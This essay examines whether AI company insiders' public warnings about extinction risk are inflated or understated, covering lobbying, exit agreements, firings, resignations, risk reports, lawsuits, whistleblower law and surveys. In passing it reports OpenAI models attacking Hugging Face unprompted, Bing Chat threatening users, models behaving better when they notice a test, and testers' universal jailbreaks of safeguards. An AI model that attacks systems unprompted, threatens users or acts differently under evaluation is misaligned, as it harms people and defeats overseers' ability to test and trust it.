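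Anthropic's draft bill angered people who share the company's fears. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and said it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He thought it read as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing ideas into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. He said the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for.

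This is good evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests influenced its lobbying, but in the opposite direction from the one Sacks alleges. A high bar for blocking models would have given Anthropic more freedom from interference, but it would not have protected the company from competitors, because it would help every developer of powerful models, including new ones.

Policy specialists had expected this kind of capture. For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists, who worried mainly that industry influence would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. An insider's warning could contribute to this overemphasis if it led legislators to write rules about extinction and neglect everything else.

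### The large firms that dismiss the danger

If talk of extinction helps large technology companies, their leaders should be eager to spread it. In December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Lovely found that Musk was the only current head of a large one to say explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about AI that matches humans in every area. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the danger overhyped, and Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven.

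According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would endanger the world. He evidently expected talk of danger to bring regulation that would hurt his company.

Lovely's survey is strong evidence against a conspiracy of all the large technology firms, but weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, which make money differently from Nvidia and Meta. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to build AI, so it would lose customers if regulation kept new developers out. Meta was giving its models away at the time. Barriers to building frontier models would have hurt both firms and helped a company that makes its money by selling access to the best models. The companies that warned about AI and the companies that dismissed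 the warnings both took positions that fit their interests fairly well.

Lovely's evidence about how individual leaders changed is more useful here. Altman talked less about extinction as OpenAI grew, and he didn't mention it at all in a September 2024 essay on the future of AI. If his warnings were meant to keep out competitors, he should have talked about it more, because a larger business has more to protect. Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits that autumn, partly to change his reputation as a pessimist. Both men returned to the danger in September 2026, when they had stock market listings to think about, but also the attack on Hugging Face.

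### A profitable rule and a real danger

In 1988 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, announced that it would phase them out. It was also developing substitutes to sell, so it stood to gain from a worldwide ban. The ozone hole was still real, and scientists who didn't work for DuPont had measured it, so nobody had to rely on the company's word.

A company can likewise profit from AI regulation and be right that AI is dangerous. Its motive gives a listener some reason to discount the warning, more than in DuPont's case, because nobody has measured the risk of extinction. But the motive is a much stronger reason to distrust the company's choice of remedy, because a real danger would support many responses. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Coxon called for a pause. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has said that the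 agency could enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. Anthropic prefers evaluators and pacing. A listener convinced of the danger still has no reason to pick Anthropic's answer over the others, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to prefer it.

The insiders' expertise is also less useful for choosing a remedy than for identifying risks. Hubinger knows a great deal about how models go wrong, but that doesn't qualify him to judge whether a court in Washington can act fast enough to stop one, or how a testing rule would affect a startup. Economists, lawyers and regulators know more about those questions, and many of them own no shares in Anthropic.

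Outsiders can also read a proposed law for themselves, but they can't examine an unreleased model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that within four days of Politico's report, outsiders had read through Anthropic's draft bill and objected to it, and Anthropic had promised to revise it.

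## The case that insiders understate the danger

In both the advertising theory and the theory about competitors, self-interest makes insiders sound more alarmed than they are. Others think it has the opposite effect. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the chief executives of AI companies are "if anything, lowballing the danger". On this view, an insider who warns of a 10% chance of extinction may have already lowered the number to something he can say without losing his job or his friends. A listener who lowers it again to allow for bias would move it even further from what the insider believes.

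Reasons for insiders to hold back are easy to find. Evidence that they actually do is scarcer.

### Shares and colleagues

An employee whose savings are mostly company shares loses money if a warning lowers the share price. Critics who call the warnings advertising expect them to raise the price, so they conclude that the same employee will exaggerate. The argument therefore depends on how investors react, and there is little evidence on that. Share prices slipped on 14 September at the prospect of slower development, but years of general warnings did no visible harm to Anthropic's valuation. An employee could reasonably conclude that he can call AI dangerous without hurting the value of his shares, but that he would lose money by saying his own company should delay its next model.

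Colleagues can make a danger seem normal. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes AI researchers around the water cooler trading guesses about the chance of catastrophe, usually in double-digit percentages. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei once put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and pointed out that this left a 75–90% chance that "everything goes fine". Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

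Getting used to a risk probably affects an insider's tone and willingness to keep working more than it affects his estimate. An insider who is no longer shocked by a 20% risk can still report that number accurately.

The page argues more persuasively that insiders' estimates may be too low because they have no track record to base them on. A contractor who has built hundreds of bridges can say from his records that one in five runs late. If a contractor who has never built one says there is at most a 20% chance of trouble, he has probably picked a number that admits some risk without worrying the customer. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. The people who thought in 2015 that alignment might be very difficult also weren't the ones who founded OpenAI.

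This is a good reason to suspect founders of optimism. But the page's writers believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, so 25% was bound to look low to them. A reader who starts at 1% can agree with them about contractors and still think 25% is too high. The page's writers also suspect that, around 2015, executives could raise tens of millions of dollars from worried funders by calling AI a threat to the world.

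### Secrecy agreements and dismissals

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

Until then, the silence of former OpenAI staff was hardly evidence that they had little to complain about, because those who had signed away the right to complain were as quiet as those who had no complaints.

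A company can also discourage frankness by firing people. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said it was his job to talk to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

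Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not explained which information was involved or what the researchers did with it. But the firings could silence other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had already chilled its culture of open disagreement. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong has a reason to tell METR as little as possible. Outside reviewers would then learn less, since they depend partly on staff to tell them where to look.

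### Anthropic's August risk report

Comparing two versions of one document provides better evidence that a company has understated something. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and later let METR read a private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main measures, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". METR agreed that the catastrophic risk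 from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Since 1.97 is less than 2, Anthropic could defend its public sentence as literally true, but it left out its own doubt. The omission counts against the advertising theory, because a company trying to impress investors three months before a share listing would gladly have rounded up. Anthropic may have preferred the lower figure because a higher one would have drawn attention to its warning threshold, but nobody outside the company knows.

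This is one sentence from one company, and Amodei made the acceleration his main public concern a month later. METR could make the comparison only because Anthropic showed it the private version. Readers of most companies' safety reports have no second version to compare them with.

### Industries that cast doubt on harm

Older industries have understated dangers on a much larger scale. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies promoted biased science that cast doubt on the risks, and told the press there was not yet enough evidence to act.

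The paper quotes a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a physicist who opposed action on the climate in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. It removes the names so that readers have to guess who said what. This is hard, but the difficulty only shows that people use the same words to stall as to express honest caution, and sometimes the evidence really is too weak to act on.

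Companies can help keep the evidence of danger weak. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Casper and colleagues argue that if governments wait for strong evidence before requiring companies to disclose this kind of information, the evidence may never arrive.

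*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), an article by seventeen researchers, argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt far-reaching policies. Five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several of its authors had unlisted affiliations but did not identify those affiliations.

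Those ties don't make the article wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton also oppose acting on speculative estimates of AI risk, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one group. But a reader who discounts Hubinger's alarm because of his shares should discount these five researchers' caution for the same reason. Headlines about Hubinger name his employer, but the reader would have had to look up theirs.

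Tobacco is an imperfect parallel for these AI companies, because tobacco executives publicly denied that smoking was dangerous, while Amodei and Altman have publicly said that AI could be. The ozone case is closer, because companies disputed the danger for years before DuPont backed a phase-out that suited its business. Commercial interests can lead an industry to warn of a danger as well as to deny it.

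### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

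Plaintiffs trying to prove that a company knew its product was dangerous often have to dig through internal emails, but in this case they can quote the chief executive. Amodei's 25% figure helps the plaintiffs more than a statement that AI carries "serious risks" would, so a cautious company lawyer would now advise executives to stop giving numbers. Even if the suit fails, it makes frankness more expensive, because the companies must pay to defend themselves and other plaintiffs can copy the idea.

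Silence is also legally risky, because a company that sells shares while concealing a danger it knows about can face claims from its investors. The safest course is probably to disclose the danger in a formal filing, in language too general to be very useful. If executives sound vaguer in 2027 than they did in September 2026, that won't necessarily mean they have become less worried.

But Amodei gave his 25% in 2025 and Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026, both before the suit, so the suit is no reason to think those numbers were too low.

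### Fewer warnings or milder ones

Suppose ten researchers work at an AI company. Five think the chance of extinction is 2%, three think it is 10%, and two think it is 40%. Their average estimate is 12%.

If all ten speak publicly but each halves their estimate to avoid trouble, the public hears an average of 6%, and listeners should adjust it upwards. But suppose speaking causes so much trouble that only the two most frightened researchers do it, and they give their true estimates. The public then hears 40%, which is far above the average for all ten, and listeners who want to know what the staff as a whole believe should adjust it downwards. They should also realize that some of the eight who kept quiet are worried.

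A warning that reaches the public is therefore a low estimate only if the speaker softened it. Anthropic's August report is evidence of softening. Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private would also be evidence, but outsiders have little beyond his word for it. OpenAI's exit terms and firings are mainly evidence that fewer people speak out.

Hubinger said publicly that AI could kill everyone and went on leading alignment research at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff therefore seem to risk less by giving general warnings than the argument about silence suggests. Someone who wants to describe a particular model or decision may face much more pressure to stay silent, because that could reveal a company secret.

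### What three leavers gave up

A mechanic who tells a driver that her brakes are failing, and then pays to have her car towed to a rival garage, almost certainly believes what he told her, because he would have no reason to lose money this way if he were lying. His payment is a costly signal, an act that is informative because it would be too expensive for someone insincere. Courts reason similarly when they treat a statement against the speaker's own interest as more credible than ordinary hearsay.

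Resigning from an AI company can be evidence that a person is sincere, but only if they give something up and don't expect to get it back in another form.

| | Money given up or put at risk | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | About $2 million in shares, which OpenAI later said it would not take | Attention, and a nonprofit of his own |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Shares likely worth millions, none of which had vested | An audience of more than 100 million |
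| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Future pay | An essay in The Atlantic and national interviews |

Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, which, as Alexander notes, could have cost him $2 million in shares. Someone with nothing critical to say would have signed. If Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of losing the shares, his refusal had an expected cost of $1 million. The amount he expected to lose when he refused reveals his beliefs, even though OpenAI later backed down.

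He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. A frightened public is more likely to support such a nonprofit, so he has a new stake in what he says. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere in 2024, but it doesn't prove that every estimate he has given since is sincere.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but staff have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. If he had stayed until early November, he would have owned some shares in time for the company's listing on 19 November. Axios pointed out that others who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still holds shares in OpenAI.

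Coxon got enormous attention in return, but he could hardly have expected it. Sharma's resignation from the same company seven months earlier had drawn about 1 million views. Coxon's lost future earnings are harder to estimate. Many employers would want someone with three years' experience of pretraining, though a frontier company might now hesitate to hire him.

Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years there, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup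 keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That reply doesn't really answer Robinson's complaint that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next. OpenAI answered it better that week by shelving the launch of a model called Astra after the model failed its safety tests.

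Some readers questioned what Robinson had sacrificed. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about his resignation, quotes a demand that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. That is a fair request. After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson may have been able to leave without much financial sacrifice. He also soon discussed his resignation with NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*) and with Ezra Klein of the New York Times.

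Robinson's resignation is the weakest of the three as a costly signal, but there are other reasons to listen to him. Josh Marshall, who distrusts both AI's promoters and its doomsayers, assessed him as a witness in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026). Robinson told Klein that he had joined OpenAI in 2023 as a skeptic about catastrophic risk, and that after three years there he could no longer be sure the arguments for it were wrong. Marshall found this useful, but wondered whether Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions. Robinson may have changed his mind because he saw alarming evidence inside OpenAI, or because he worked among alarmed colleagues.

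Robinson criticized OpenAI for taking too little care before launches. He worked on 12 of them, so he could see for himself how much care the company took. He also had a reason not to make the criticism, because it reflects badly on a process he helped to run.

All three people who left could be sincere and wrong. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk $2 million shows how strongly he held his beliefs, but it doesn't make 80% a good estimate.

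### Executives and staff

Executives and engineers can have different incentives when they speak about risk. Engineers who speak out risk their jobs and friendships, and those who work on a product have a strong motive to believe it is safe. Executives are much harder to fire, and a warning may bring them influence as well as lawsuits.

A single executive may be biased in different directions on different claims. If he exaggerates how powerful his models will be but plays down how badly his company controls them, the first error raises his estimate of extinction risk and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

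Discounting everything Anthropic said as salesmanship would have made its August figure for the speed of research less accurate. But a listener who adjusted every claim upward as an understatement would have accepted too easily Amodei's September forecast that AI could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

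## The case for relying on checkable evidence instead of testimony

A listener who corrects for insiders' motives has to guess which way each claim is biased, and she may guess wrong. Some writers think she shouldn't try, because she wants to know whether a technology is dangerous, and an argument about motives can only show how far to trust certain people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take this view while believing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On their website, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they respond to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. They write that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. They want readers to ask whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence. They don't fully follow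 their own rule, because the same page also offers testimony by listing a Nobel laureate, the late Pope and hundreds of researchers who are worried.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want the debate to be about evidence, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, and that governments should not use them to justify restricting AI development.

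### The objection to extinction probabilities

Two writers raised this objection to Hubinger's "above 10%" within days. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the figure sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something other people don't. She also changed his "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shortened his timeframe by several years.

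Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic and argue that none works for AI extinction.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do when they price a policy from the accident records of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, the main things a forecaster needs to know.

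A forecaster can also calculate from an accepted theory. This works for asteroids, even though none has ever caused human extinction. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects what AI models can do today with human extinction.

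That leaves personal judgement, which cannot be justified by a good record on other questions. Someone who predicts elections well has shown no skill at predicting alien landings, and nobody could ever score a forecast of extinction. Skill at forecasting rare events is also hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Under one standard scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before anyone could reliably tell from their scores who was better.

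That number is so large because the two are forecasting different events, and most of those events are not rare. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, she is probably overestimating, because if the chances really were 1%, all 300 would fail to happen less than 5% of the time. Exaggerated fears are therefore easier to detect than the example suggests. But nobody can find 300 past events that resemble human extinction, so the objection about missing comparisons still stands.

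Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among those who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. They mention reasons for underestimation too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

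They say that a government that limits what people may build owes an explanation, unlike someone giving odds on a horse race. But a reader who is only deciding what to believe restricts nobody by moving from 5% to 8%, and she has some degree of belief whether or not she puts a number on it. She can still take from their argument that, without the reasoning behind Hubinger's figure, she learns little more from it than that a well-placed person is very worried.

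### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

They repeated the objection in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They still list the 2024 piece as foundational in their selection of their most important essays, which runs to August 2026.

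Their advice to governments has softened, though. In 2024 they said governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they thought would probably make extinction more likely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted but said it needs stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened. They want even stronger justification for measures that burden people who didn't cause the harm, or that bypass the normal lawmaking process.

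They prefer what they call resilience, making society better at withstanding attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find security flaws in their software. Competitors can match the best models within months, so they think keeping dangerous models out of circulation gains very little time.

Resilience is a good answer to people who misuse AI but a weaker one to AI that nobody controls, which is what Hubinger fears. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, made this point in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A hospital can defend itself with AI only if that AI acts in the hospital's interest. There is no defense if the attacker's and defender's systems are both misaligned. The May 2026 essay also came out two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

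### When it matters who is speaking

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is an *ad hominem* fallacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, avoid the fallacy by writing out three popular objections as numbered premises and ignoring who proposed them. One premise is that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, but they found no evidence that such talk caused the increase. They offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and made people worry.

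Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so he has a side in the dispute. Readers can disregard his affiliation here because they can check for themselves when ChatGPT came out and when the funding rose.

A reader can't check the "above 10%" figure, because Hubinger's post gives no calculation. If she accepts it, she does so because Hubinger believes it and she thinks he is a good judge. Evidence about his shares or his colleagues is therefore relevant to whether she should accept the figure.

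Likewise, the mechanic's profit on new brake pads matters a great deal if he only tells the driver that hers are worn, but not if he holds a gauge to the pad and shows her that it has 1 millimeter left, below the manufacturer's minimum of 3.

Many insiders' arguments combine testimony with claims that anyone can evaluate. Suppose a researcher says that his company's newest model hides its reasoning, and that nobody should release a model whose reasoning they can't see. Outsiders can debate the second claim on its merits, but they have only his word for the first, so his motives matter when they judge it.

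A speaker's motives are also a reason to look for omissions. A reader could have confirmed the claims in Anthropic's August report about the speed of its research and still missed the doubts that the company kept private.

### Deciding without a reliable number

The advice to judge the evidence yourself is hard to follow, because most people lack the training to assess technical evidence about AI and companies keep much of it secret, including most of what METR found informative at Anthropic. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, has better training than almost anyone. Yet he explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he doesn't know how worried he should be.

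Governments have to act before the evidence is good, and doing nothing is also a choice. Katja Grace, who has led four large surveys of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policy always depends on guesses about the future. Someone who decides to rush a technology has guessed that its harms will be small, even if he never states a probability. Grace would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She calls her respondents' answers rough estimates and doesn't claim that they forecast well. She thinks the answers are often a better reason to investigate further than to act on the exact numbers.

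A commenter on the 2024 essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could distrust all these forecasts and still be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. The question is fair, since their claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented technology.

The AI Futures Project accuses them of treating deep uncertainty as if it were safety. Its example is a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020, which described two reactions to Covid. Some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a disaster. Others thought the world was too hard to model and that very bad outcomes were unlikely, though they couldn't say exactly why. The comparison is a good argument against complacency, but it makes forecasts of AI extinction look better supported than they are, because the people worried about Covid had daily case counts and a history of pandemics to go on.

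Unreliable probability estimates can also do damage when someone multiplies them by the number of lives at stake. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is right, but nobody has measured the 0.1%, and the same method makes almost any guess about extinction outweigh everything else a government does. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough to decide the choice.

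Risk estimates are easier to check when people publish the reasoning behind them. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) sets out four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments could ban the research, powerful AI could have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable AI whose goals would. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. With a 30% chance for each, it is 24%. The inputs are still guesses, but readers can see which ones they disagree with.

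Another approach is to choose policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of risks. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends this because nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do. LawAI still assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, so its argument depends on at least a rough estimate of that likelihood.

### Government testing

Outsiders would not have to trust an AI company as much if someone else examined its models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It tests, among other things, whether models can help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology and chemistry.

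According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. A company praising its safeguards or an employee despairing of them could each support their view by quoting only part of this finding.

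The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A reader might question the Commerce Department's motives because it also promotes American industry, but DeepSeek publishes its models, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on them.

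Nobody outside the company can repeat a test on an unreleased model, and government testers get access to such models only if the company cooperates, which Anthropic reportedly declined to do in September. A test also shows only what a model did during the test. That can confirm or refute an insider's claim that a model can hack a bank, but it is much weaker evidence about models that don't exist yet, or about models that behave better when they notice a test.

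Companies also learn from accidents that testers never see. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and European regulators may pass the information to American ones. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty has important limits, and cases like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind.

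### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on the status of their reports.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. That probably includes Hubinger but probably wouldn't have included Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Covered employees can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The act does not list journalists, X, or METR as recipients, so it would not obviously have protected Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR,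 though other laws might.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by covering contractors and former employees and by protecting reports of a substantial danger even if nobody had broken a law. Employers couldn't use contracts to make staff give up these rights. Both camps in the dispute over AI's future support protecting whistleblowers. But in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that Washington had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides want, such as transparency rules and audits.

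Legal protection makes a whistleblower's claims easier to check, though it doesn't make them true. It lets him hand documents to an official who can demand more. It also makes speaking less risky, so the fact that someone spoke is weaker evidence of his sincerity. But more of his moderately worried colleagues may speak too, so the public would hear from a less extreme sample of the staff. An employee's silence is also a little more reassuring when he has a safe way to report.

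### Liability for false statements

An executive can exaggerate in an essay at little legal risk, but exaggerating in a prospectus carries more. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*.

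Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money on the shares can sue over a false statement or misleading omission in the offering document if it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can't recover more than the offer price, which totals $81 billion for Anthropic's offering. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a frontier developer makes them, but its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to matter much to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

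Before Anthropic's filing became public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied its risk section, offering "no guarantee" that the company's products wouldn't cause the collapse of civilization. The State of AI, a news site, saw a legal problem if Anthropic played down the danger, because the company's head of alignment research was already on record contradicting that position.

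Investors sue companies for hiding risks but hardly ever for exaggerating them, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. A warning of catastrophe in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that catastrophe is likely. A reassurance is stronger evidence, because a company takes a legal risk when its filing says that a particular safeguard works or that no serious incident has occurred.

Opinions are harder to punish than false statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can sue if the company didn't believe the opinion, or if it misled them by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis.

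Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November includes both checkable fact and opinion. A court could use internal records to check whether the company had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but the company based that claim partly on a forecast about future models. The same records might show whether the executives believed the forecast and what evidence they had, but the court could not tell any better than anyone else whether it was right.

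## Whether insiders are more worried than outsiders

If shares and salaries made insiders afraid, people who have neither should be less afraid. Several research groups have asked people outside the leading companies how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, so readers can check this without deciding whether to trust Hubinger or Amodei. Scott Alexander's reply to the marketing theory, that independent experts are just as worried, depends on what those people answered.

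People gain nothing commercially by exaggerating in an anonymous survey, so their answers show what they believe rather than what they would say in public. If company researchers and academics give the same anonymous answers, a stake in the industry probably hasn't changed many researchers' beliefs, though an executive could still exaggerate in public. Matching answers could also come from two biases that cancel out, for example if owning shares makes people more alarmed and loyalty to a project makes them less so.

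### Who joins, who rises, who leaves and who speaks

A selection effect is a distortion caused by hearing from people who are not typical of those who could have spoken. AI companies and the press select people at four or more points.

People who think AI will never amount to much are unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and those who are sure it will kill everyone may refuse to help build it, so hiring leaves out some people at both extremes of opinion about AI.

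Some critics who fear AI claim that the companies also keep pessimists out of positions of power and promote people who are optimistic about solving the problem. One of these critics knew of nobody at a leading company who put the risk above 50%. Amodei's estimate of 25% fits this claim, and so does Kokotajlo's current estimate of 80%, because he works outside the companies. The claim seems to contradict Marks, who said that concern rises with seniority, but both could be true. If a company loses its most frightened people and seldom promotes those who see no danger, most of its managers will be worried enough to talk about the risk but not enough to stop developing AI.

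Frightened employees also have an extra reason to leave, and most of the former employees the public hears from are frightened ones. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified to build frontier models and one company employs 100 of them.

| Group | Think the risk is 1% | Think it is 10% | Think it is 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 researchers | 600 | 300 | 100 | 8.6% |
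| The company's 100 staff | 30 | 60 | 10 | 11.3% |
| Its 10 managers | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8.2% |
| The 14 staff who leave in a year | 3 | 6 | 5 | 22.4% |
| The 5 leavers who explain why in public | 0 | 1 | 4 | 42% |

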